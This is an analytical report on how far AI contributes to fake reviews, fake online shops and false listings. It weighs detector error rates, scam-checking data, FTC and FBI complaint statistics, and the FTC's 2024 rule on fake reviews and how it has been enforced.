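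The share of reviews a platform flags also limits its false positive rate, since a detector can't wrongly flag more reviews than it flags in total. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 reviews as AI-generated in 2024, or 0.7% of submissions. Assuming it checked every submission, its false positive rate must be below about 0.7%. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, or 2.3%. If its false positive rate were 1%, over 200,000 of those reviews would be human-written. Both companies may have chosen a strict threshold to avoid flagging honest writers, but that also lets more AI text through.

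A review correctly flagged as AI-generated isn't necessarily fake. The next table uses the same 10,000 reviews and the detector with a 1% false positive rate. It assumes that 13% of the reviews are fake, the middle of Alma Economics' range, and that a third of the AI-generated reviews are fake, an invented figure.

| | Reviews | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated and fake | 100 | 90 |
| AI-generated and honest | 200 | 180 |
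| Human-written and fake | 1,200 | 12 |
| Human-written and honest | 8,500 | 85 |

The detector flags 102 of the 1,300 fakes, or 8%. It also flags 265 honest reviews, so deleting every flagged review would remove more than two honest reviews for every fake. The results would improve if AI wrote a larger share of the fakes. A better detector would help little, because even a perfect one would flag only 100 fakes, along with the 200 honest reviews that customers wrote with AI.

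### How many of the fakes are AI-generated?

Tripadvisor's Foley says most AI-generated reviews are genuine and come from ordinary travellers who want to polish their writing. Tripadvisor removes them anyway, because it doesn't want the site to fill up with reviews that sound alike. Foley has seen far more evidence than outsiders have, including how reviewers behave on the site, but the company hasn't published a breakdown that others could check.

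Tripadvisor's published figures give another ceiling on AI's share of fake reviews. Even if all 214,000 AI-generated reviews it removed were fake, they would equal only 8% of the 2.7 million fakes it caught. The Transparency Company's figures gave a ceiling of about 23%. Dividing Pangram's 3% by Alma Economics' 11% to 15% gives a ceiling of 20% to 27%, although the two studies cover different reviews from different years. All of these ceilings would be too low if detectors miss a lot of AI text, which is likely when someone is trying to avoid them. They also rest on data from 2025 or earlier, so AI could have written a larger share of the fakes since.

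Lerman and colleagues avoided detectors, reasoning that if people use AI to write fake reviews, reviews should change just after AI gets better or cheaper. They compared Trustpilot reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a model or cut its prices.

A sale or a postal strike in the same fortnight could also affect a company's reviews. The researchers therefore used verified reviews, which they assumed were much harder to fake, as a comparison group. They subtracted the change in a company's verified reviews from the change in its unverified reviews.

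After OpenAI's announcements, the share of one-star reviews among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The average rating fell by about 0.02 stars. Verified reviews barely changed. The effect came mainly from announcements of new models rather than price cuts, and it was strongest for the companies with the fewest reviews and those with the most.

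It makes sense that price cuts had little effect, because even the 2023 price was too low to put many people off. Generating a thousand reviews of the length used in the earlier estimate, including the instructions to the model, would have cost about 61 cents at the price OpenAI set for GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 and about 26 cents after a cut in January 2024.

The researchers think some firms use AI to write fake negative reviews of competitors. Readers are especially likely to believe such reviews. The researchers also found short bursts of reviews after new models came out, which look more like a campaign than customers acting independently.

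The evidence for AI-written attacks is indirect, though. The researchers expected AI text to make reviews more alike, but they found no significant change in the reviews' similarity or length. New models also reach ordinary customers through ChatGPT, and customers with real complaints may be more willing to write them up when the tool improves. Those reviews would be AI-assisted but not fake.

Extortion is another possible explanation. Samantaray writes that scammers demand payment from businesses to remove fake one-star reviews, and that Google has upgraded its systems to stop them. The scammer doesn't need to be a competitor or know the trade, and a language model would help him write believable complaints about a business he has never visited.

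Lerman and colleagues do not estimate what share of reviews is AI-generated, because their method detects only the change around each announcement. It would miss anyone who was already using AI to write reviews and carried on as before. They also could not see the reviews that Trustpilot had removed. If Trustpilot's filters are better at catching a business's praise for itself than attacks on others, fake praise could be common among submitted reviews but rare among published ones.

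## How common is AI in fake shops and false listings?

Nobody knows what share of fake shops use AI. A review platform can count the reviews it receives, but no organisation has a list of every online shop. Security companies, scam-checking services and police forces count only the shops they come across, and few of them check for AI. The best-known result is that 74% of suspected scam shops use AI.

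### Where the 74% comes from

According to Focal News' *AI Is Making Fake Online Stores Harder to Spot This Holiday Season* (2026), people submitted more than 250,000 shopping websites to Scamwise, a scam-checking service, between March and October 2026. Its system classed over 100,000 of them as "definitely" or "likely" scam stores, and 74% of those stores used AI-generated content.

These sites are not a random sample, because people often submitted a site after something about it looked wrong. Garbled lettering or an oddly perfect face tends to make shoppers suspicious, so the sample may contain a larger share of obviously AI-made shops than people usually encounter. Fake shops that looked normal, whether or not they were made with AI, were less likely to be submitted to Scamwise.

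The result also depends on how Scamwise recognised AI content, which the news account does not explain. A shop might count because AI built the whole site or because it wrote one product description. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) reports that AI-text detectors work well mainly on clean prose, whereas web pages mix many kinds of text with layout code. Its researchers therefore ran a detector on several prose-like pages from each site and then judged the site as a whole. This method is harder to use on a fake shop, which may have little prose beyond an "About us" page and a copied returns policy.

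Scamwise says that a site's age is one of its strongest signals, so the shops it flags are bound to be younger than average. This partly explains why 40% of them were less than 90 days old when checked. If its system also treats AI-generated content as a warning sign, the 74% is too high for the same reason.

Scamwise also reported that a previously unseen scam store turned up roughly every three minutes. Over the 245 days from March to October, that comes to about 118,000 stores, so this is much the same figure as the "more than 100,000" flagged stores. The rate reflects how often people submitted new sites, which may be quite different from how often fraudsters opened them.

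About 20% of the confirmed fake-store submissions had web addresses containing a tag that platforms add when someone clicks a link or advert, which gives some indication of how people reached the shops. Of those, 42% had a Google tag, or about 8% of all confirmed submissions. Google objected that its tag can outlast a suspended advert or be copied from one fake site to another. Facebook's tag also appears on unpaid links, so neither tag proves that the platform was running a scam advert at the time.

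### Honest shops use AI too

Even if the 74% figure is accurate, it shows little about AI and fraud without the same figure for honest shops. Small retailers may also use AI to write descriptions or tidy up photographs, and Bot Mutiny's *Fake stores can look ready for your holiday order* (2026) points out that generated advertising is not fraudulent in itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper comes across 1,000 unfamiliar shops and 50 of them are fake. If 74% of the fakes use AI content, that is 37 shops. The chance that a shop with AI content is fake then depends on how many of the 950 honest shops also use it.

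| Share of honest shops that use AI | Honest shops with AI content | Fake shops with AI content | Chance that a shop with AI content is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 37 | 28% |
| 40% | 380 | 37 | 9% |
| 74% | 703 | 37 | 5% |
| 90% | 855 | 37 | 4% |

The 74% is the same in every row. Before looking at the content, the shopper would put the chance of fraud at 5%. If honest shops rarely use AI, finding it makes fraud more than five times as likely. If they use it as often as fraudsters do, finding it doesn't change that chance, and if they use it more often, AI content is very weak evidence that the shop is honest.

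Scamwise could probably supply part of the missing comparison. Up to 150,000 of the submitted sites were not classed as scams, and the share of those with AI content could be compared with the 74%. People had often been suspicious of these sites too, so they would not represent honest shops in general, but both groups reached Scamwise in the same way.

Netcraft reported in 2024 that more than 66% of the sites running on SHOPYY, a Chinese shop platform, were fake stores. On that figure, a shop's use of SHOPYY was a strong warning sign. This is closer to what a shopper needs than Scamwise's figure, because it gives the chance that a shop with a noticeable feature is fraudulent, rather than the chance that a suspected fraud has the feature.

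### Counting the shops

Spokeo, an American data company, counted 65 online stores copying 60 brands as of 15 November 2026, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026). The brands included UGG, L.L. Bean and Converse. The copies reproduced logos, product pictures and marketing language, and someone could build one in hours instead of days or weeks. Spokeo's co-founder, Harrison Tang, told CBS News that AI makes such sites much easier to build. He may well be right, but Spokeo counted lookalike shops, and a fraudster can copy a shop's pictures and text without AI.

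Sixty-five is also tiny compared with the size of the networks that security companies have found. ScamWatchHQ's *Inside a Network of 20,000+ Fake Shops* (2026) describes an operation mapped by Malwarebytes that ran all its domains from 36 internet addresses, averaging more than 550 shops per address. The Hacker News' *CTM360 Research Reveals 30,000+ Fake Online Shops Impersonating Fashion Brands* (2026) covers another campaign. DoppelCart, a card-stealing network with more than 119,000 domains, still had over 105,000 active stores when researchers scanned it, according to ThaiCERT.

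Published research on these networks mostly describes copying. The 20,000 shops shared identical templates with different brand names pasted in, and DoppelCart's stores copied their listings, descriptions, logos and images from legitimate shops. Some operators may also have used AI, for example to write the code that fills the templates, and a visitor to the finished shop could not tell.

Counting domains exaggerates the number of fraudsters and may miss some of their shops. Scammers can rebuild a fake shopping site within hours of its removal (Pogorelec, 2026, *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown*), so one operator can add many domains to a list. Silent Push's *GhostVendors Exposed* describes a group with thousands of fake marketplace sites that advertised on Facebook for a few days and then stopped. Its adverts then disappeared from Meta's public advert library,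 where investigators might have looked for them.

Recorded Future's *Purchase Scams* (2026) reports 1,800 merchant accounts, which let a business take card payments, across 2,500 scam shopping sites in the first half of 2026. That is about 1.4 sites per account, compared with more than 550 per internet address in the Malwarebytes case. The samples are different and a site may use several accounts, but the contrast fits the earlier evidence that an operator can multiply shops far more easily than ways of getting paid.

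### Has the number grown since AI arrived?

Security companies' counts of fake shops have risen fast. Netcraft identified 110% more fake stores between August and October 2024, and then more than 9,000 new domains on SHOPYY alone in four days that November. Part of that rise was seasonal, because fraudsters prepare for Christmas as real shops do. Gen Digital, whose blocked shops Bever examined, avoided this problem by comparing the same season in two years. It blocked almost 260,000 fake-shop domains in October and November 2025, about four times as many as a year earlier. Scamwise states that detections of fake websites of all kinds across the industry grew about 47-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but it gives no source.

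Reports from the public in Japan have grown far more slowly. The Japan Cybercrime Control Center, which collected the fake shops Shimamura and colleagues studied, also counts reports of such sites. It received 18,738 in the first half of 2025, 9.2% more than a year earlier, according to Trend Micro. The Saitama Prefectural Police's notice on fake shopping and scam sites (2026) gives the center's total for 2025 as 31,047. If both figures count the same kinds of report, the center received about 12,300 in the second half of the year, a third fewer than in the first.

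Both trends could be real. If AI and automation make shops cheaper, operators will open more of them, but the number of people who land on one still depends on adverts and search rankings. Many of the Japanese reports were about shops people had found through search results or links in emails. The comparison is loose, though, because Gen's figures are worldwide and people report only the fake shops they recognise.

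A count also grows when investigators get better at searching. Karasawa and colleagues compared two ways of finding fake shops through Google. One repeated the same six search phrases and reached no new websites from the third round onwards. The other searched again with common words from pages already classified as fake, combined with phrases such as "deep discount". After four rounds it had reached about 7.6 times as many websites. Not all of those were fake shops, and on a test set of 42 pages, the researchers' software caught every fake but also flagged three of the eight legitimate pages. A reader who compared the two totals without knowing the methods might conclude that fake shops had multiplied.

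### Ghost stores

AI is easiest to see in ghost stores, because a fake family business needs faces and a history. The Associated Press (2026) described one, Melia & Co, whose website showed a woman hand-knitting a Christmas design and said she was closing her little studio. Another, Olivia Westwood Boutique, was supposedly run by twin sisters whose mother had opened it in 1972, and it held a sale for what would have been her 95th birthday.

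ABC News found dozens of such shops, selling everything from hats to lamps. But investigators often choose their cases because the pictures look AI-generated. Which? describes the boutiques it ordered from as ones that used AI to promote themselves, so the fact that all of them used AI doesn't show how common it is among ghost stores in general. Investigators might never have noticed a store that used stolen photographs of a real knitter.

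The warnings from Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, do not depend on whether a store used AI. To prove that a store falsely claimed to be local, the regulator has to show where the business operates, not whether a person or a model wrote "proudly Australian".

Ghost stores may also be missing from official counts. *Online shopping scams*, a page from Australia's scam-reporting service, Scamwatch, states that about half of the fake or malicious websites taken down in a recent three-month period ran shopping scams. The page describes a scam in which the buyer pays and receives nothing, while a ghost store usually sends something. Scamwise, however, uses "ghost stores" for shops that take payment and ship nothing, which are not the kind the ACCC warns about.

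### What shoppers report

The security company Malwarebytes surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 28% said they had experienced an AI-related shopping scam in the previous year. CyberSec24's *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026) reports that some had received products that looked very different from the pictures, and others had paid professional-looking websites that never sent the order.

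Those experiences were common before generative AI. A misleading picture may be a stolen photograph of a better product, and a polished website may be a ten-year-old template. Respondents saw only the result, and Bot Mutiny notes that their accounts cannot show which tool, if any, a scammer used.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam messages that people had posted on Reddit, reports that its researchers also could not distinguish AI-written messages from human-written ones. Shoppers in the British experiment could not reliably do so with product reviews.

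Malwarebytes' *2026 AI Scams* (2026) reports that 85% of respondents found it hard to tell scams from the real thing, up from 66% a year earlier, and that 22% had been misled by AI-generated photos or product reviews. Someone completely taken in by an AI-generated photo would not know to report it, and someone who bought a bad jumper from an ordinary cheat might blame AI, so the true share could be higher or lower than 28%.

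Younger people were more likely to report an AI-related shopping scam. The share was 42% among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 30% among Millennials, 22% among Generation X and 9% among Boomers and older people. Younger people may buy more from adverts on social media, where many fake shops find their customers. They may also be quicker to suspect AI when a purchase goes wrong. The survey data don't show how much each explanation contributes.

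Malwarebytes ran the survey from 1 to 17 March 2026 but published the 28% figure in a holiday shopping warning that November, so the figure does not describe the Christmas season. The company sells software that detects scams. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people believe AI has cheated them, which may matter to honest shops that use AI.

### False listings on maps and rental sites

A false business listing needs so little text that a fraudster can produce thousands from a spreadsheet. AI is more useful for the photographs and reviews that go with the listing.

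Google's removals of business profiles have fallen since 2022, but the totals include false profiles made with or without AI, and the company has changed what it reports. The fall is therefore not good evidence that AI made no difference.

A few large operators could account for many of the removals. The Department of Justice said Premium Home Service had over 15,000 listings on Google, and about 870 companies of that size would have as many listings as the roughly 13 million Google removed in 2025. The removals probably also leave out hijacked listings such as Arney Plumbing's, where the remedy was to correct the phone number rather than delete the profile.

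Evidence about false rental and holiday listings is mostly individual cases. Typically, the fraudster advertises a home and collects a deposit, like the private landlord in the ScamWorld tests who asked for $150. Stolen photographs of a real flat work well for this. Some holiday scams need no false listing at all. SecurityBrief UK reports that criminals have used booking platforms to send messages that mention the traveller's genuine reservation. The property and its reviews may both be real, so a platform's count of deleted false listings would not include this kind of fraud.

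## What do consumer complaints say about losses?

Complaints are a better guide to consumers' losses than counts of fake shops and false listings, which don't measure them. In the United States, the FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) hold millions of complaints. Reports of online-shopping fraud to the FTC peaked in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rose only slightly in the two years after its release. The figures can't show how many of the sellers used AI, because buyers rarely know how a seller made the page that fooled them.

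### How a complaint becomes a statistic

The FTC has collected complaints since 1997, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Consumers can report fraud directly to the FTC. Police forces, other agencies and the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of non-profit business watchdogs, also pass on complaints they receive. Business Law Today's *Consumer Sentinel Data as a Business Law Tool* points out that the FTC does not verify these reports. The FTC's Consumer Sentinel database received 6.5 million reports in 2024, of which about 2.6 million concerned fraud.

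The FTC's online-shopping category covers hidden costs, late or missing deliveries, and guarantees that the seller refused to honour. Its total can therefore include a complaint about an honest shop that posted a parcel late, but it probably leaves out one about a fake local plumber, because the customer bought the repair by phone.

The closest category to shopping fraud in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is "non-payment/non-delivery", which covers buyers who received nothing or lower-quality goods, and sellers who shipped goods and were never paid. Each complaint has only one crime type, and fake rental listings belong under real estate fraud. IC3 analysts review complaints where they think it appropriate, adjust the losses and remove duplicates as far as they can.

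The BBB reviews the reports people send to its Scam Tracker website and publishes them in searchable form, according to the BBB Institute's *BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026). The BBB also passes complaints to Consumer Sentinel, so adding the two totals would count some people twice.

### Who complains

Most victims never appear in any of these databases. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced a mass-market fraud complained to the BBB or a government body. If the same share applied to online shopping, the FTC's 387,398 reports in 2024 would represent about 8 million people. This estimate is rough because someone who lost $30 on a jumper is probably less likely to complain than someone who lost $3,000.

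Leppert, writing for Pew, reports that 74% of adults who had lost money to an online scam or attack had not reported it. The two studies covered different frauds and different kinds of report, but both suggest that complaints come from a minority of victims.

Younger adults do complain about shopping. People in their twenties filed 8,331 non-payment and non-delivery complaints with the FBI in 2025, compared with 9,743 from the much larger group aged 60 or over. Customers of ghost stores may be less likely to appear in complaint data. Heather Harris, for example, got her money back through her bank, and a buyer in her position has little reason to file a complaint as well.

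### Online-shopping fraud since 2020

The FTC's reports are the best series for comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Pew Research Center's *Reports of online shopping fraud have fallen since 2020* gives the number of reports for each year to 2024. The last column of the table shows losses to all scams that began on social media, where many fake shops advertise.

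| Year | Online-shopping fraud reports | Change on the previous year | Losses to all scams that began on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 434,002 | | $261 million |
| 2021 | 462,949 | +7% | $789 million |
| 2022 | 368,419 | −20% | $1.2 billion |
| 2023 | 380,750 | +3% | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | 387,398 | +2% | $1.9 billion |
| 2025 | No figure by August 2026 | | $2.1 billion |

Reports fell by a fifth in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year. They then rose by 5% over two years but stayed well below their 2020 level.

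The pandemic makes 2020 and 2021 poor years for comparison. ABA Banking Journal's *FTC: Online Shopping Complaints Rise During Pandemic* (1 July 2020) reported a dramatic increase in complaints about fraud and undelivered goods. Purchase scams were already common by then. The BBB Institute (2020) had ranked them among its three riskiest scams for three years running, most recently a few weeks before shops closed. The FTC also began including internet auctions in its online shopping category in October 2020, which would have raised the 2021 count a little.

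According to Leppert, reported losses to online-shopping fraud rose 10%, from $394.3 million in 2021 to $434.4 million in 2024. American consumer prices rose by about 16% over the same period, so the losses fell slightly in real terms. The median loss fell from $150 to $130. Dividing the 2024 total by the number of reports gives an average of about $1,100, so a small number of large losses must account for much of the money.

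Online shopping was the second most common kind of fraud reported to the FTC in 2024. It made up about 15% of fraud reports but only about 3.5% of the $12.5 billion that people reported losing. A rise in total fraud losses is therefore very weak evidence about fake shops.

The FTC received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scams may have become more effective, in some cases because of AI, or people who had only received a suspicious message may have stopped reporting it. The shares cover every kind of fraud, so they don't show whether shoppers became easier to fool.

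Losses to scams that began on social media tripled between 2020 and 2021, before most people could use a language model, and rose by about three-quarters between 2022 and 2025. Investment scams took $1.1 billion of the $2.1 billion lost in 2025, but shopping scams were the most common. According to the FTC, over 40% of the victims of social media scams said they lost money on an order they placed through an advert. Most of the orders never arrived, and people who did receive something often got counterfeits or goods very different from the picture. Many parcels came from China, and the cost of sending them back made a return pointless, as it nearly did for Harris.

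### Why 2025 is hard to compare

The FTC put total reported fraud losses at about $16 billion in 2025, roughly 25% more than in 2024. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* covers testimony by an FTC official, Greisman, who attributed part of the increase to a sharp rise in losses of $100,000 or more. Losses that large are rare in small-scale fraud such as fake clothes shops.

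The FTC's complaint database, Consumer Sentinel, added 70 data sources in 2025, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). It has nearly 180, so about two in five may be new. Some of them may send few reports, but the number of complaints could rise because the FTC now receives more of those that people were already making elsewhere. The FTC also stopped collecting reports during the 2025 government shutdown, which may have lowered the number.

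The FBI has published figures for its nearest category for 2025, and they are easier to compare with earlier years.

| Year | Non-payment and non-delivery complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50,523 | $309.6 million | $6,129 |
| 2024 | 49,572 | $785.4 million | $15,844 |
| 2025 | 56,478 | $503.4 million | $8,913 |

Losses more than doubled in 2024 while the number of complaints fell, then dropped by about a third in 2025 while complaints rose by 14%. A small number of very large cases can cause such swings. Fifty losses of just under $10 million each would account for the whole increase in 2024. The FBI gives no median for the category, but its averages are so far above the FTC's median of $130 that they probably reflect large commercial deals as well as household shopping. The number of complaints is therefore a better guide to small frauds than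 total losses are.

That 14% rise is the strongest sign of growth in either government series. It is still modest compared with the growth in fake shops, as the number of fake-shop domains that Gen blocked roughly quadrupled between late 2024 and late 2025. Both could be true if operators opened many more shops but cheated fewer people with each one.

BBB figures rose much faster than the FTC's. Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Report Highlights Riskiest Scams and Growing Fraud Trends* puts Scam Tracker reports at 146,000 in 2025, up 80% from 81,000 in 2024. Nearly 30% of them, or roughly 43,000, were about online purchase scams, and about 90% of the people who reported one had lost money. Digital Journal describes an earlier analysis of BBB reports by Incogni, which sells a personal data removal service. Incogni found that reports of online shopping fraud in 2023 were nearly double those in previous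 years, while the FTC's count rose by 3% that year.

The FTC's series is a better guide to the national trend than the BBB's because it covers far more people and includes complaints from the BBB. Shopping fraud reports in the BBB series rose sharply just after ChatGPT's release, but that may be because the BBB's Scam Tracker became better known.

### What the FBI means by "AI Related"

In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893.3 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints to IC3 and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

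The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. The mark is a "descriptor", which the FBI uses only for tracking and can add only once the complaint has a crime type. The definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI. A person who put her savings into a fake "AI trading" platform would presumably mention AI in her complaint, even if the fraudster never used it.

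Later accounts make a stronger claim. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a study of a criminal forum, describes the same 22,000 complaints as involving "AI-enabled fraud". Some of them surely did, but we can't tell how many from the FBI's definition.

Most of the losses were unrelated to shops. The table compares AI-related losses with total losses in each of several categories.

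| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that crime type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise, in which criminals trick firms into transferring money | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
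| Non-payment and non-delivery | 609 | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud made up 71% of AI-related losses, while non-payment and non-delivery made up 0.4%. The FBI's examples of how criminals might use AI include cloned voices, fake celebrity endorsements of investments and scripts for romance scams, but no fake shops.

This breakdown is incomplete. The listed crime types add up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves out 8,868 complaints and about $95 million. Even if all the missing money came from non-payment and non-delivery, that category would make up only about 11% of AI-related losses. The FBI's counts of complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency also differ, with 7,623 in its table of AI-related complaints and 8,712 in its table of cryptocurrency complaints, although both tables should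 contain the same cases.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the group's estimate for all online crime is higher than the FBI's by about the same ratio. The group therefore seems to have assumed that victims who don't complain would mention AI as often as those who do. The estimate corrects for people who never complain, but it keeps the FBI's loose definition of AI-related and still leaves out victims who did not realise that a criminal had used AI.

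### What complaints could reveal about AI

The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. Only 609 of the 56,478 non-payment and non-delivery complaints it received, or about 1%, referred to AI. Even if the share of fake shops with AI-generated content were only a tenth of Scamwise's 74%, most buyers who complained about such a shop would not have mentioned AI. People mention it much more often when asked, as in the survey where 28% reported an AI-related shopping scam. Their answers may be guesses, though, and unprompted complaints usually describe what the buyer paid for and what arrived.

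Complaints would be more useful if AI changed the number of people who lost money. A doubling of shopping fraud between 2022 and 2024 would almost certainly have appeared in the FTC's complaint data, unless victims also became half as likely to complain. The data are too coarse to detect a small effect. Reports rose by about 5% over those two years, which could have happened with no change in the number of victims if the share who complained had risen from 4.8% to 5.05%.

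The count could also have stayed steady despite widespread use of AI. Operators who once copied a template may have switched to an AI site builder and cheated the same number of people. Or shopping fraud might have kept falling after the pandemic if AI had not made it cheaper. The FTC's national totals have no comparison group, such as the verified reviews in the Trustpilot study, to help estimate what would have happened without AI.

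A rise in complaint figures does not by itself show that AI is the cause. The National Consumers League's *Top Ten Scams* analysed 1,376 complaints from 2025, found that the share involving phishing and spoofing had risen by 85.6%, and named AI as a likely cause. The FBI received over a hundred times as many complaints about phishing and spoofing that year, and its count fell by 1%, but reported losses to those frauds tripled from $70 million to $216 million. AI-written messages could explain higher losses from nearly the same number of complaints, but so could a few expensive cases, as in the FBI's non-delivery figures for 2024.

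## What does the FTC's rule on fake reviews forbid, and how has it been enforced?

The FTC can act against a business over a fake review without proving whether a person or a model wrote it. Its Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials, in force since 21 October 2024, bans reviews that misrepresent the reviewer or the reviewer's experience, and courts can fine businesses that knowingly break it. None of the known cases under the rule depends on the use of AI. The FTC's one case against the maker of an AI review writer, Rytr, relied on older law, and the FTC cancelled the resulting order after about a year.

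The rule did not begin as a response to generative AI. The FTC first asked for public comments in November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When it published a draft in July 2023, it cited reports that AI tools made fake reviews easier to write, according to its notice of the final rule, *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024).

### Six banned practices

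The FTC attached the rule's text to its *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to companies it suspected of breaking the rule. Most of the bans apply to businesses, which include individuals who sell products or services, but two apply to anyone.

| Banned practice | Who can break the ban | What they must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews and testimonials | A business that writes, creates or sells them | No knowledge required |
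| | A business that buys fake reviews of itself, obtains them from insiders or publishes fake testimonials | It knew or should have known they were false |
| Paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative | A business | No knowledge required |
| Insider reviews and testimonials that hide the connection | An officer or manager who writes one | No knowledge required |
| | A business that publishes an insider's testimonial | It knew or should have known of the connection |
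| Review sites that a company secretly controls and presents as independent | A business | No knowledge required |
| Suppressing bad reviews | Anyone who uses threats or false public accusations, or a business that hides bad reviews and presents the rest as complete | For accusations, that they were false, or recklessness about it |
| Fake followers, likes and views | Anyone who sells or buys them to exaggerate commercial influence | They knew or should have known they were fake |

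The ban on fake reviews covers reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. The misrepresentation must be material, meaning that it could affect a buyer's decision. A star rating counts as a review even if it has no text.

FTC staff advise that the ban does not cover opinions, so a customer who claims to like a blouse she dislikes has not violated it. Ordinary consumers cannot be liable for the reviews they write, even if they are paid to praise a phone charger they never plugged in, but the seller who paid them can be. Someone who writes fake reviews for a living counts as a business and can also be liable.

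The Facebook deals that He and colleagues documented, in which a seller refunded the price in exchange for a five-star review, would break the ban on paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. This would be so even if the shopper had used the product, loved it and disclosed the refund. The condition can also be implied, as when a restaurant offers a coupon to customers who "tell us how much you loved your visit". A business may pay for reviews if it accepts bad ones too, although hiding the payment could still break the general law against deception.

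The FTC dropped from its final rule a proposed ban on reusing reviews written for one product to sell a substantially different one. That leaves a gap for sellers who take over someone else's genuine reviews instead of faking their own. Whoever changed the phone number on Arney Plumbing's Google listing did not need to write or buy a review, because the plumber's genuine ones were already there. In such a case, the FTC would have to rely on its general powers.

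### What a business should have known

If a business has a chatbot write fifty reviews from invented customers, the FTC can show a violation without proving anything more about what the business knew, because the business created the fake reviews itself. A business that buys reviews from a broker, however, can argue that it thought they were genuine.

According to FTC staff guidance, businesses have no general duty to investigate each review, but they must not ignore clear warning signs. For example, reviews may appear too soon after purchase for anyone to have tried the product, arrive in an unusually large batch or describe the wrong item. A business that hired someone to generate reviews and ignored such signs could be liable because it should have known the reviews were fake.

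To get a business fined, the FTC must also show that the business knew its conduct was deceptive or unfair and prohibited by the rule, or that the circumstances made this plain. The FTC can seek compensation for injured customers without proving that, so a careless business might have to repay customers without being fined.

The maximum fine was $53,088 per violation in December 2025, and the FTC normally raises the maximum each January for inflation. If a court counted each fake review as one violation, a business with ten one-star ratings could face fines of up to about $1.6 million for the 30 fake five-star reviews needed to raise its average to 4.0. Courts can impose much less than the maximum.

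### How the rule covers AI

The rule does not mention AI, but the FTC says in a footnote to its notice that the rule covers AI-generated reviews. The same three tests apply whether a person or an AI wrote the review.

FTC staff take the same approach to AI avatars in adverts. The rule prohibits them only if the underlying testimonial is false. An avatar that reads out a real buyer's words would probably not break the rule, although it could still be deceptive under the FTC Act, the agency's founding law. A celebrity's avatar that recommends a product without the celebrity's permission would break the rule if viewers were likely to think the endorsement was real.

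Of the four kinds of fabrication described earlier, the rule covers reviews and testimonials but not false listings or storefronts. A ghost store that invents a retiring hatmaker, for example, misrepresents the seller rather than a customer. That may well be illegal, but the FTC would have to pursue it under its general power against deception.

### Why platforms are mostly exempt

The rule exempts businesses for merely hosting reviews that other people write, as Google, Amazon and Yelp do. The exemption still applies if the host invites customers to write reviews or combines their ratings into an average. The rule doesn't require hosts to check whether reviews are genuine.

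The exemption for hosts does not protect a real or fake shop that writes or buys reviews for its own website. It also does not apply when a business uses a review in its advertising, because the review then becomes a testimonial.

Consumer groups, some individuals and at least one review platform asked the FTC to add duties for platforms. The FTC replied that this was beyond the scope of the rule, which it aimed at those responsible for "inarguably unfair or deceptive" practices. One individual commenter said that large online retailers gain little from making sure reviews are accurate. The rule does not change that incentive, even though platforms hold the account data that outsiders would need to trace fake reviews.

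### What the rule added to older powers

Fake reviews were illegal even before the FTC's rule, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC had been bringing cases about reviews for years. In 2017, for example, it took action against trampoline sellers who ran supposedly independent review sites.

The FTC had difficulty getting money from offenders. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency usually used to sue directly in federal court did not allow it to win refunds for consumers. The FTC instead had to win its own administrative case, wait for any appeals, and then sue in federal court and prove that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest.

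When a business breaks a specific FTC rule, the agency can seek compensation in a single lawsuit. It can also ask for fines, which the general ban on deception does not usually allow for a first offence. The trampoline sellers would face fines if they did the same thing today.

Only the FTC and the Justice Department can enforce the rule. Customers and honest competitors cannot sue under it, although state officials and private plaintiffs may be able to use other laws.

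### Enforcement since October 2024

The FTC has used the rule against Growth Cave, which sold courses on running an online business. On 22 December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies. The letter template gives two examples of suspect conduct: paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and collecting reviews from people who had never used the business.

The letters told recipients to stop any violations, try to get doubtful reviews removed from other websites and reply within five business days. They also quoted the maximum fine. The letters were not formal findings, but they make later fines easier to win because a company that kept violating the rule would struggle to claim that it did not know about it.

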